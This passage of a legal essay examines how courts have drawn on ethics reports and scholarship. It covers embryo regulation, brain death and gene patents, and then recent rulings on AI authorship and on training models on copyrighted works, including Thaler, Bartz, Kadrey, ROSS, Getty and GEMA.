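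The Alliance also argued that if the judges read the definition broadly, they should read the ban on replacing nuclei broadly too, which would outlaw the new method. The judges refused because Parliament had prohibited one specific procedure, and the new method was a different one. Scientists could therefore apply for a licence to clone embryos for research, and a team in Newcastle received the first one in 2004.

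Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from law lords* disputes Bingham's claim that Parliament did not know in 1990 that an embryo could be created without fertilisation. It says that cloning of this kind appears in the Warnock report. This is only half right, because the committee's version started with a fertilised egg, and it dismissed development from an unfertilised egg alone ("virgin birth") as impossible in humans for the foreseeable future. The broader point that Parliament could have known is stronger, because Steen Willadsen had cloned sheep in 1986 using unfertilised eggs and cells from early embryos. Even so, it is hard to believe that MPs who tried to ban cloning meant to leave one form of it completely unregulated.

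The report influenced the case in two conflicting ways. Bingham extended the Act by relying on its purpose, which came from the report's main idea that nobody should handle human embryos outside the body without a licence. But the ban had apparently also adopted the report's account of how cloning would work, so it missed the technique that scientists actually developed. Parliament corrected the definition in 2008, with a bill to regulate all human embryos outside the body, however they were created (House of Commons Library, 2008).

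### "Suitable" embryos

Raj and Shahana Hashmi's son Zain had beta thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, and needed a transplant from someone with matching tissue. The couple conceived another child naturally, but he was not a match, according to Progress Educational Trust's *What the House of Lords Hashmi ruling really means*. Each pregnancy had about a 3 in 16 chance of producing a matching child without the disease, since each child had a three in four chance of not having the disease and a one in four chance of matching Zain. The Hashmis wanted doctors to create embryos by IVF, remove a cell from each, and test it for the disease and the tissue type.

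The Warnock committee had called this test embryonic biopsy and thought it unlikely to be feasible for a considerable time, but doctors reported the first pregnancies after such testing in 1990, the year of the Act. The statute has no separate rule for choosing a child by tissue type. It lets the regulator, the HFEA, license practices to find out whether embryos are "suitable" for placing in a woman, if it thinks those practices are necessary or desirable for helping women to carry children.

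The HFEA agreed to license the testing, and Josephine Quintavalle, who ran the campaign group Comment on Reproductive Ethics, challenged the decision in court. In *Regina (Quintaville) v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2002), the High Court ruled for her because a tissue match does not help a woman carry a child. The Court of Appeal disagreed five months later. The House of Lords then had to decide what "suitable" means.

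Quintavalle's side said that an embryo is suitable if it can become a healthy child. But a woman can carry a baby with beta thalassaemia to term, so if suitability depended only on the pregnancy, doctors could not even screen for the disease. Once the Act allowed a mother to consider what sort of child she would have, nothing in the word "suitable" limited her to considering the child's health.

In *Quintavalle v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2005), the Lords unanimously upheld the regulator's power. Lord Hoffmann described "suitable" as an adjective "which leaves its content to be determined entirely by context", giving the example that a hat suitable for Royal Ascot will not suit a cattle market. An embryo could therefore be suitable because it met the needs of this mother, who wanted a child able to help Zain.

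That reading gave the regulator very wide power, but the judges found reason in the Warnock report to think Parliament had intended it. The committee had considered sex selection for purely social reasons. It was "dubious" about the practice on a wide scale, but made no positive recommendation and asked for the question to stay under review. It also wanted the new regulator to oversee "those sensitive areas which raise fundamental ethical questions". Parliament then passed an Act that banned a short list of practices outright and left the rest to the regulator. The Act did not ban selecting embryos by their characteristics, although the report had raised the subject.

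The judges relied on the committee's deliberate choice to leave some questions undecided and on its plan for who should decide them later. They did not have to agree with any moral view about children born to help a sibling. The Act's structure alone might have supported the same conclusion, but without the report the judges would have had much weaker evidence that Parliament had deliberately left such choices to the regulator.

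The HFEA could refuse a licence even when it had the power to grant one. In 2002 it had turned down another family, the Whitakers, whose sick son's condition did not appear to be inherited, so the embryos would have been tested only for a tissue match. It changed that policy in 2004. According to BMJ's *Law lords give the go ahead for creation of “saviour siblings”*, the Lords thought the HFEA's discretion was wide enough to cover even selection on social grounds, though it was unlikely to grant such a licence.

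Parliament later narrowed that discretion. Cherkassky notes in *Quintavalle* that the 2008 Act included tissue testing for a sick sibling in a limited list of permitted purposes. The same Act banned selecting a child's sex for social reasons, a question the committee had left open 24 years earlier.

### *Davis v. Davis*

Tennessee had no statute on frozen embryos when Mary Sue and Junior Davis divorced and could not agree on what to do with their seven. In 1989 the trial judge decided that human life begins at conception and gave Mary Sue custody of the embryos, as if they were children. An appeals court gave the couple joint control. By the time the case reached the Tennessee Supreme Court in 1992, Mary Sue had remarried and wanted to donate the embryos to another couple, while Junior wanted the clinic to discard them.

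The court turned to an ethics report of the American Fertility Society, a professional body for fertility doctors. The report set out three views of the early embryo. Under the first, it has the rights of a person; under the second, it has no more status than other human tissue; and under the third, it deserves special respect but not full rights. The society preferred the third view, and the judges agreed. They held that such embryos are "not, strictly speaking, either 'persons' or 'property'", but belong in an "interim category".

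The court also used the society's term "preembryo", which covers roughly the first 14 days of development. Clifford Grobstein, a biologist on the society's ethics committee, and Anne McLaren, who had served on the Warnock committee, had both promoted the term. Opponents said it was invented to make embryos sound less human. By using it, the Tennessee judges accepted a line that ethics bodies had drawn for laboratory research and applied it to a divorce.

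A category between persons and property does not determine who should win, so the court set out an order of questions. It would follow the couple's present wishes if they agreed, and otherwise any earlier agreement between them. If there was none, it would weigh their interests. The person who did not want to become a parent should normally win, unless the other person could not reasonably have a child another way. Junior won because he did not want to become a parent and Mary Sue did not want to use the embryos herself. John Robertson, a law professor at the University of Texas, had argued for a very similar scheme in articles that the court cited.

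This is unusually good evidence for the direct route because the judges named their sources, borrowed distinctive terms, and had no statute or binding precedent to follow. Other approaches were available. In 1989, a federal court in Virginia had applied property law to decide whether a clinic had to hand over a couple's frozen embryo. Without these sources, Junior might well have won anyway, since joint control already gave him a veto, but the court's method would have been very different. The number of sources also makes the support look broader than it was, because Robertson sat on the society's ethics committee and had testified at the trial.

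The Tennessee decision did not bind other states. New York's highest court enforced a couple's signed agreement in 1998, while the highest court in Massachusetts refused two years later to enforce one that would have made a man a father against his will. In 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court held that frozen embryos count as children under the state's wrongful death law, a position close to the one the Tennessee court had rejected.

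British law took a fourth course. The Warnock report had recommended that if a couple disagreed, the decision should pass to the body storing the embryos. Parliament instead let either partner withdraw consent at any time before the embryos were used. Natallie Evans challenged this rule after her former partner withdrew his consent. Doctors had removed her ovaries, so the six stored embryos were her only chance of having a genetic child. That fact would have counted in her favour under the *Davis* test, but the Act gave it no weight. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights held by 13 votes to four that Britain was entitled to have such a clear rule. The Warnock report's recommendation on disagreements between partners therefore had no effect in Britain.

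### Brain death

By the 1960s ventilators could keep people's hearts beating after their brains had stopped working. Doctors and judges had long identified death by the end of breathing and circulation, so a patient in this state was legally alive. In August 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed a new test for death. Its reasons were that patients with no hope of recovery were a burden on families and hospitals, and that the old definition caused controversy over taking organs for transplant.

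The committee described how to recognise a permanently non-functioning brain. The patient would not respond even to pain, would not breathe during three minutes off the ventilator, and would have no reflexes. A flat electroencephalogram, which records the brain's electrical activity, would help confirm the diagnosis. Doctors would first rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs, and repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later. The committee thought no new statute was needed, because the law already left the fact of death for doctors to determine.

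That was optimistic. In Virginia, William Tucker sued surgeons who had transplanted his brother Bruce's heart in May 1968, a few months before the committee reported. At the 1972 trial, the judge considered telling the jury to apply the traditional definition of death, which would have put the surgeons at serious risk of losing. He eventually let jurors consider the loss of brain function, and they found for the surgeons.

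Kansas passed a statute defining death in 1970. Two years later the lawyer Alexander Capron and the physician and ethicist Leon Kass published a model law under which legislators would state in general terms what counts as death and doctors would choose the tests that show it. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, which a presidential commission recommended to every state in 1981, works in the same way. Under the act, a person is dead when either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain" have irreversibly stopped, and doctors must determine this by "accepted medical standards".

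Some courts accepted brain death as a legal standard without a statute. In *Commonwealth v. Golston* (1977), a man convicted of murder argued that the doctors who turned off his victim's ventilator had caused the death. Massachusetts's highest court rejected this argument and accepted that a person whose brain has wholly and permanently stopped working is dead. In *In re Bowman* (1980), about a five-year-old boy on a ventilator, the Washington Supreme Court adopted the standard of the new uniform act, though the state had not enacted it, and left the choice of tests to the medical profession.

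The courts' acceptance of brain death is hard to credit to the Harvard committee alone. French neurologists had described the condition in 1959, and ventilators and transplants would have brought the question to the courts anyway. The committee contributed a procedure that American hospitals could adopt at once. By the time most judges considered the issue, doctors were already declaring deaths this way, and a court that rejected the practice would have implied that those doctors had killed their patients. The report thus influenced the courts through professional standards, whether or not judges had read it.

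The arrangement also let doctors change their tests without a change in the statutes. American neurologists, for example, stopped requiring an electroencephalogram in most cases. But the general definition can still lead to disputes. In *In re Guardianship of Hailu* (2015), a father objected when a Nevada hospital declared his daughter dead, pointing to electrical activity in her brain. Courts had trusted the doctors' tests for decades, but the Nevada Supreme Court did not treat that custom as enough. It asked whether the neurologists' guidelines were the accepted standard, and whether they tested for the loss of "all functions", as the statute requires, and sent the case back for evidence. The state legislature settled the matter in 2017 by naming the guidelines in the law.

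### Patents on a bacterium and on genes

Judges have been much less receptive to ethical warnings in patent cases. Ananda Chakrabarty, a scientist at General Electric, had developed a bacterium that could break down several components of crude oil. The US patent office refused to patent the organism itself because it was alive. When *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* reached the Supreme Court in 1980, scientists had been debating the dangers of genetic engineering for years. They had paused some experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions, and the government had issued safety guidelines in 1976.

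Opponents of the patent brought these worries to the court and cited warnings from Nobel laureates about pollution, disease and a loss of respect for human life. Chief Justice Warren Burger called this a "gruesome parade of horribles". He wrote that the court was "without competence to entertain these arguments", and that Congress should weigh them. He also doubted that refusing patents would stop the research. The court held, by five votes to four, that the bacterium was patentable because a human being had made it.

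The majority did use some earlier writing. Burger relied on congressional reports from 1952, which said that patents could cover "anything under the sun that is made by man". Those reports helped to show what the patent statute meant, as the Warnock report did for the 1990 Act. The warnings about genetic engineering concerned whether patents on life were wise, and neither the statute nor any precedent made that the test. The four dissenters did not rely on the warnings either. They argued that two statutes protecting new plant varieties showed that Congress did not think the general patent law covered living things.

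In the dispute over gene patents, official bodies had studied the patents' practical effects in detail. Myriad Genetics held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which certain mutations greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The patents let it control US testing of these genes. In 2010 an advisory committee to the US health secretary reported that gene patents could restrict patients' access to tests. It recommended that Congress protect from liability anyone who infringed a gene patent while testing patients or doing research. This change would have left the patents in place.

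Congress did not act, but doctors, patients and researchers had already sued to invalidate Myriad's patents. In *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a natural piece of DNA is "not patent eligible merely because it has been isolated". It allowed patents on complementary DNA because complementary DNA does not occur naturally. It is a laboratory copy of a gene that leaves out the parts that do not code for protein. Several laboratories announced their own BRCA tests within a day of the ruling.

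The ruling gave patients much of what the advisory committee had wanted, but on a legal ground the committee had not needed to consider. Justice Clarence Thomas relied on patent precedents, above all *Chakrabarty*, to decide whether Myriad had made something or only found it. He did not use the findings about access to tests in his reasoning. The Justice Department's brief in the case, which contradicted the patent office's long practice of granting gene patents, is more likely to have influenced the ruling. It proposed the same distinction between isolated and complementary DNA that the Court adopted, and Thomas cited the government's position when he declined to defer to the patent office.

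Australia's reports were even further from the eventual ruling. In 2004 the Australian Law Reform Commission recommended against excluding genetic material from patents. It preferred applying the ordinary requirements more strictly and protecting researchers. Yvonne D'Arcy, who had survived breast cancer, challenged Myriad's Australian patent. Two lower courts upheld the patent, but in *D'Arcy v Myriad Genetics* (2015) the High Court of Australia unanimously ruled against the company. The main judgment treated the claims as in substance about genetic information, which Myriad had not made, and found that granting a patent would extend the law further than a court should. Unlike the American court, the High Court also rejected the claims to complementary DNA.

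The commission had asked how to limit the harm from patents that officials had been granting for years, whereas the High Court asked whether officials should have granted them at all. Advice that assumes the current legal position is right can be sensible for a minister but of little use to a court that must decide whether it is right.

### The genome project's ethics programme

The US government made its largest investment in advance ethical work through the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990. James Watson, its first director at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), committed 3% of his budget to studying the project's ethical, legal and social implications, and the share later rose to 5%. The programme, known as ELSI, paid for research on matters such as genetic testing, privacy and discrimination by employers and insurers.

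Evaluators disagreed more about the use of the scholarship than about the scholarship itself. In 1992 a House of Representatives committee complained that ELSI had no reliable way of turning research into policy. Kathi Hanna described the programme as "a missed opportunity?" in the title of her 1995 assessment. The programme had to fund independent scholars and advise the government, while relying on funding from the scientific agencies it was studying. In 1996 a review for the NIH and the Department of Energy, which ran its own part of the programme, recommended separating research from policy advice. Much of the advisory work then moved to committees that reported to the health secretary, including the one that later studied gene patents.

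These evaluations looked mainly at publications and legislation, so they contain little evidence about courts. ELSI's clearest link to law is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars employers and health insurers from discriminating based on genetic information. A working group within the programme recommended protections for health insurance in 1993, and proposals for the workplace followed. Public fear of genetic discrimination and a long campaign by patients' groups also helped bring about the Act.

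The first case under the Act to reach a jury involved a situation that ethicists had spent little time on. Someone kept leaving faeces in a Georgia grocery warehouse, and the company, Atlas Logistics, took cheek swabs from two employees to compare their DNA with the evidence. Neither matched, and both sued. Atlas argued that the Act covered only tests revealing a person's risk of disease, the kind that had led Congress to pass it. In *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics* (2015), Judge Amy Totenberg held that the statutory definition of a genetic test contained no such limit. A jury awarded the two men about $2.2 million, which a cap on damages later reduced. They won because Congress had defined a genetic test more broadly than the problem it had in mind, and Totenberg followed the literal definition. The Lords in *Quintavalle*, by contrast, had used a statute's history to reach beyond its literal words.

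## What rulings on AI have taken from earlier writing

In the Georgia warehouse case, Judge Totenberg began with the text of a statute, as have most judges who have ruled on AI since 2023. They also had plenty of earlier writing to draw on. American officials had been writing about computers as authors since 1966, and scholars had argued for years about whether a company may copy books to train software before courts decided the first disputes over AI training.

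Seven rulings show what courts did with this material. Two involve Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who wanted the law to recognise one of his machines as an inventor and another as an author. He lost in the UK Supreme Court in 2023 and again in the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), where the judges cited a 1978 report by CONTU, a commission on computers and copyright. Three more American rulings concern the use of copyrighted text as training data. The Northern District of California decided *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) and *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) within days of each other in June. The third, Judge Montgomery-Reeves's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), is the first by an American appeals court. The last two rulings, *Getty Images v Stability AI* in London and *GEMA v OpenAI* in Munich, both date from November 2025.

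| Question | Ruling | Earlier writing available | Did the court use it? | What decided the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a machine be an inventor? | *Thaler*, UK, December 2023 | Articles proposing AI inventors | The judges rejected the idea | The wording of the Patents Act 1977 |
| Can a machine be an author? | *Thaler*, US, March 2025 | CONTU's report and Copyright Office papers | Yes, as supporting evidence | The wording of the Copyright Act of 1976 |
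| May a company train a model on copied books? | *Bartz*, June 2025 | Articles on machine learning; a draft Copyright Office report | One analogy resembles an article's | The purpose of the training, and the piracy of some copies |
| The same | *Kadrey*, June 2025 | The same | The judge had voiced the Office's main idea before its report appeared | The authors' lack of evidence |
| Is an image model an infringing copy? | *Getty*, November 2025 | Articles on whether models contain copies | The reasoning rests on the statute and evidence | A finding that the model stored no images |
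| Does a model copy lyrics it can reproduce? | *GEMA*, November 2025 | Computer science research on memorisation | Yes, as evidence | Lyrics that the chatbot reproduced |
| May a competitor train a search tool on legal summaries? | *ROSS*, September 2026 | The same articles and draft report as in *Bartz* | The reasoning rests on precedent | The competitor's purpose |

No court in the seven cases reached its result because a report or article had recommended it. The American *Thaler* ruling made the most use of a law reform body's work, so it is the best case for judging how much such work influenced a court.

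### CONTU and the human author

In 2019 Thaler asked the US Copyright Office to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He named his "Creativity Machine" as the only author and himself as the owner. The Office refused because no human had created the picture. Thaler confirmed that the machine had made it autonomously, but argued that this should not prevent registration.

Thaler's case involved no human contribution at all, which is unusual because people who use AI to make pictures usually contribute something to the result. The case came close to being a law teacher's invention. Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, is a law professor who had argued in a 2016 article that patent law should recognise computers as inventors. Scholarship helped to bring about the lawsuit, as it did in *Carney v. Adams*, and here the scholar also argued the appeal.

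Judge Patricia Millett, writing for the D.C. Circuit, relied first on the text of the Copyright Act. The Act never defines "author", but it describes authors in ways that do not fit machines. An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own property. The copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some of the author's rights pass to a widow, widower or children. Other provisions refer to an owner's signature, an author's nationality and the intentions of joint authors. When the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools, with owners who maintain and repair them.

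Millett argued that the provisions taken together make sense only if authors are human, not that any one of these features is essential. An author may have no children, and in the nineteenth century married women wrote books that qualified for copyright even though the law stopped them from owning the copyright.

She then turned to the Copyright Office's practice. In 1966 the head of the Office told Congress that the crucial question about computer works was whether a human was basically the author and the computer "merely" an assisting instrument. In 1973 the Office adopted a rule that works must "owe their origin to a human agent". Three years later Congress passed the current Copyright Act, which kept the word "author". When Congress re-enacts a word that has a settled official meaning, courts infer that it meant to keep that meaning.

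Congress created the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU) in 1974 to study, among other things, works that people make with computers. Its final report found "no reasonable basis" for thinking that a computer contributes authorship. It compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter, an "inert instrument" that does only what a person directs it to do. Millett wrote that the inference about settled meaning applied with "double force" because the commission Congress had chosen to study the issue agreed with the Office.

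CONTU reported in 1978, two years after Congress passed the Act, so its report was advance reasoning for the judges of 2025 but could not have informed the legislators of 1976. Millett gave two answers to this difficulty. She cited published summaries of CONTU's meetings in 1975 and 1976, at which no member had suggested that a computer could be an author. She also pointed out that Congress, which had the report by 1980, amended the Act's rules on computer programs that year without changing the provisions on authorship. The second answer is better, because what a commission's members did not say at meetings is weak evidence of what legislators meant by a word.

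The result in the judgment does not depend on the CONTU passage. Millett wrote that the Office's rule "reinforces" the natural meaning of the text, and she used CONTU to support that rule, so the report backed only a secondary argument. The trial judge, Beryl Howell, had reached the same result in 2023 from the text and earlier cases. Another federal appeals court had already held, in a dispute about a wildflower garden, that authors must be human.

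The historical argument would have been weaker on its own. The 1966 statement described questions of computer authorship as difficult and only just emerging, and the Office's formal rule was three years old when Congress acted. Millett was generous to call this "well-settled", but the text supported the Office so strongly that she didn't need a stronger historical argument.

In a 1986 report, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, disagreed with CONTU. It called it misleading to think of computer programs as inert tools like cameras and typewriters, and suggested that a computer might sometimes be a co-creator. Millett does not mention the report in her opinion. She had a reason to prefer CONTU, which was working while Congress was drafting the Act and had a specific mandate to study the question. But a lawyer who reads only her opinion would think that Congress's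 advisers had all agreed.

Millett used CONTU's report to show what "author" meant in the 1970s, not to describe Thaler's machine, so it did not matter that the report's description of computers was plainly out of date by 2025. A report with an outdated account of technology can still be good evidence of what a word meant when a legislature used it.

Millett used newer writing differently. She cited a January 2025 Copyright Office report, which advised against changing the law on AI-generated works, and a December 2024 report by a congressional task force. She used them to show that policymakers were already studying the subject, which was a reason for the court to leave it to them. Law professors had filed a brief for Thaler, and she quoted their complaint that the Office's guidelines on human contributions are "somewhat paradoxical". She then set the complaint aside because a picture with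 no human author did not raise the question of how much human involvement is enough, which most artists who use AI would like a court to answer.

Thaler asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, he argued that the Act already accepts non-human authors, since a company counts as the author of what its employees create, and that a strict test of human control would threaten copyright in photographs. The petition cites several law review articles, including one by Dan Burk. The California Supreme Court had quoted Burk's criticism of trespass claims in its *Hamidi* ruling, but Thaler's petition cites his article only towards the end, to argue that the issue was important enough to hear.

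The government's lawyers urged the Supreme Court not to hear Thaler's case. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) reports that outside groups on both sides of the debate wanted the Court to clarify the law, and cites a complaint in one brief that the Court's "continued silence" was no longer helpful. The Court declined the case without comment on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). Such a refusal sets no precedent, so Millett's reading binds only courts in her circuit.

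### Britain's rule for works without an author

A British committee under the judge John Whitford had reached much the same view as CONTU a year earlier. It reported in 1977 that a computer is a tool, like a slide rule or a paintbrush, and that the author of its output should be whoever devised the instructions and supplied the data. In the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, Parliament instead recognised that some works have no human author. The author of such a work is legally "the person by whom the arrangements necessary for the creation" were made, and the copyright lasts for 50 years.

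The British rule on computer-generated works was meant to ensure that somebody owned them and had a reason to invest in producing them. When ministers brought the bill to Parliament in 1987, they presented it as the first copyright law in the world to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. Thaler could plausibly have owned his picture in Britain, since he could say that he had made the arrangements for its creation by building and running the machine.

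Almost nobody has used the rule in court. The only well-known English case to apply it is *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), about a video game of pool. The images on the screen depended partly on how the player aimed, and the maker of a rival game disputed who had created them. Mr Justice Kitchin held that the author was the man who had designed the game and written its rules, not the player. Nova still lost, at trial and on appeal, because its rivals had not copied a substantial part of its game.

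Courts have said little about the rule partly because people rarely need it. Ordinary copyright is enough if a person has contributed some creative choices. The rule is also hard to apply. Courts now ask whether a work is its author's "own intellectual creation", a test the rule's drafters did not have to face, and a work without a human author seems bound to fail it. Nobody knows, either, who makes the "arrangements" when a customer types a sentence into a model that a company has spent years building. A judge who gets such a case will be bound by the statute but have almost no help in applying it.

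In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government asked whether to keep the rule on AI authorship, and in March 2026 it proposed removing the rule. If Parliament agrees, it will repeal the rule without any court having applied it to generative AI.

### Two judges and one library of arguments

The American disputes over training data depend on fair use, a defence that lets people copy protected work for some purposes without permission. Under the Copyright Act, courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. A use is "transformative" if it serves a new purpose, which counts in the defendant's favour. The factors are so open to interpretation that a good article could in theory have a large effect on how courts apply them.

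In "Fair Learning" (2021), Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey argued that companies should generally be free to train software on copyrighted work, because the software learns ideas and facts that copyright does not protect. Benjamin Sobel had warned in 2017 that fair use might not excuse systems that learn from authors' expression and then replace those authors in the market. Judges William Alsup and Vince Chhabria, of the same San Francisco court, later issued rulings two days apart that differ in roughly the same way.

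In Alsup's case, three authors sued Anthropic over its book collection. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Alsup held that using the books to train Claude was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. He also held that scanning the printed books was fair use, because the company had merely replaced paper copies it owned with digital ones, but that keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not.

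IPWatchdog's *Judge Calls Anthropic’s Training of LLMs with Authors’ Works ‘Quintessentially Transformative’* (2025) quotes the *Bartz* judge's comparison of the models to a "reader aspiring to be a writer". He also compared the competition authors might face from AI to what they would face if schools taught more children to write well. This reasoning sounds like Lemley and Casey's, but the similarity alone doesn't show that their article influenced the ruling.

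Alsup probably arrived at the analogy without Lemley and Casey's article, as any lawyer might. Lemley and Casey thought fair use was a much harder question when a company trains software in order to copy expression, such as a singer's style. Alsup found that Anthropic valued these authors' books precisely for their expression, because its customers wanted Claude to write as compellingly as the authors did. A judge following the article closely would have hesitated over this, but Alsup did not treat it as an obstacle. According to Kilpatrick Townsend's *GenAI Training Data*, he relied partly on a 2014 appeal ruling that let university libraries scan millions of books to make them searchable.

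Scholars had written much less about the issue that cost Anthropic money, which was where its copies came from. Most work on machine learning and fair use dealt with whether training was lawful. Alsup distinguished the earlier book-scanning cases on the source of the copies. Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that the libraries in those cases already held authorised copies, whereas Anthropic had started with none. The company then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Defenders of the discard thesis can fairly cite this part of the case, since evidence about how a few employees obtained some files mattered more than the theory.

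Chhabria disagreed with Alsup's reasoning. He called the comparison with schoolchildren "inapt", because a child who learns to write cannot produce countless competing books in a fraction of the usual time. In his view, the most important factor is harm to the market, and a model trained on biographies or romance novels could flood the market with similar works even if it never repeated a sentence from them. He called this market dilution and wrote that in most cases training on copyrighted books without permission will probably be illegal.

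Meta still won. The thirteen authors who sued it offered two other theories, which Chhabria called "clear losers". They "barely" mentioned dilution and produced no evidence of it. Chhabria stressed that his ruling covered only those thirteen people and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

### The Copyright Office's draft

On 9 May 2025, six weeks before *Kadrey*, the Copyright Office published a view very close to Chhabria's in a "pre-publication version" of a report on AI training. The report covers when training involves copying, when that copying may be fair use, and how licensing might work (Jenner & Block, *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*). The Office accepted that AI output can harm authors by diluting the market for works of the same kind, though it conceded that this was "uncharted territory".

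Chhabria described the theory in open court before the official body published it, so the report may not have given him the idea. At a hearing on 1 May, eight days before the report came out, he told Meta's lawyers that a product able to generate endless competing works might obliterate the market for a writer's books. The report would still do well on the first two questions of the test for influence, since he could read it while the case was pending and he adopted the theory under the same name within weeks.

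The Office may have strengthened the judge's confidence or given him vocabulary, but he cannot have got the central idea from its published report. The pages where he first sets out the theory cite Supreme Court decisions on market harm and a treatise by William Patry, but not the Office. Anyone comparing only the published report with the published ruling in *Kadrey* would get the order of events wrong.

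The report's standing has been uncertain ever since. The White House dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, the day after its release, and Perlmutter sued. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to suspend an order that keeps her in her post while the case continues. Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* suggests that the Office may now publish a final version, which would help copyright owners in court. Even a final version could persuade courts but not bind them. In *Thaler*, Millett noted that courts must use their independent judgment about what a statute means.

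Chhabria's discussion of dilution is itself reasoning done in advance. *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) describes it as a new theory that he developed in dicta, since Meta won without it. In practice, it shows the next group of authors who sue what evidence to bring. No higher court has reviewed it. Contreras (2026), a law professor who keeps a table of these cases, recorded in July that nobody had taken an immediate appeal from the fair use ruling and that the parties were heading for trial on other issues.

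### An ordinary copyright case

The first appeals court ruling on AI training concerned an older kind of AI. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each with a legal question and several passages graded by how well they answered it. They based many of the questions on headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in an opinion. Editors at Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters, write headnotes for each opinion.

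The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, largely left the case for a jury in 2023 because the facts were in dispute. He changed his mind and in February 2025 ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* calls this the first American decision on fair use and AI training data. The Third Circuit affirmed the ruling on 29 September 2026.

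Montgomery-Reeves called the appeal "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and rejected the idea that it was about the future of legal technology. Her view is consistent with Frank Easterbrook's argument that general legal rules should govern disputes about new technology. She compared the purposes for which the two companies used the headnotes. Westlaw uses them to help people find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a product that does the same. ROSS had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

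ROSS pointed out that its customers never saw a headnote. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the court dealt with the precedents behind this argument. Google could scan whole libraries because its search tool served a different purpose from reading the books. Software companies could copy a rival's code when they had to do so to make their own programs work with it. ROSS could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions, but it used the headnotes because that was quicker. The court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying".

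Fifteen law professors had supported Thomson Reuters in a November 2025 brief (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors*). Their side won, but Bibas had reached the same result nine months before they filed. The cases both sides had always relied on explain the ruling better than their brief does.

How far the reasoning extends is now in dispute. The judges emphasised that ROSS's system wrote nothing of its own, but copyright lawyers expect other courts to test the reasoning almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. For example, a developer that trains a chatbot on news articles can argue that the chatbot serves many purposes besides reporting news, and a publisher can reply that customers ask it for the news.

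Judge Sidney Stein in New York will have to choose between such arguments in the combined lawsuits of newspapers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. He accepted 56 amicus briefs on 6 November 2026 (Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). OpenAI has quoted 20 briefs in its favour, including one from the US government, and several attack the dilution theory (Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The Copyright Office's draft and the government's brief support opposite sides, so Stein can find official support for either result. If he cites some of these documents, it will be very hard to tell whether any of them influenced him.

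A hearing in California a week earlier suggests that judges feel they lack facts about the AI products in their cases. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and the judge called the company's fair use arguments "slippery". Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports her concern that she could not get clear answers about which categories of AI output were at issue. Scholars cannot supply that information, because it depends on what Anthropic's product did.

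### What a model contains

Courts have used earlier computer science research as evidence. Computer scientists have shown that language models can "memorise" some of their training data and, given a suitable prompt, reproduce long passages nearly word for word. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German collecting society that represents songwriters complained that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple requests. The Munich Regional Court drew on the research to explain how this could happen, and held on 11 November 2025 that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics.

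OpenAI relied on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, which the European Union adopted in 2019. The court thought the exception covers copies that a company makes to analyse a text, but not a lasting copy inside the model, which it did not think served that purpose. Legislators had written the rule before generative AI was a mass product, so the judges had to decide how it applied to a technology that uses the analysis afterwards. The ruling was open to appeal.

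A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion about a different model. Getty Images argued that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that Stability AI had brought it into Britain. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that the statute's word "article" could cover something intangible, on the same principle that let the House of Lords apply an old definition to cloned embryos. But she found that the model does not store or reproduce the photographs, so it could not be a copy of them. Getty had already dropped its claim about the model's training because it could not show that this took place in Britain. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

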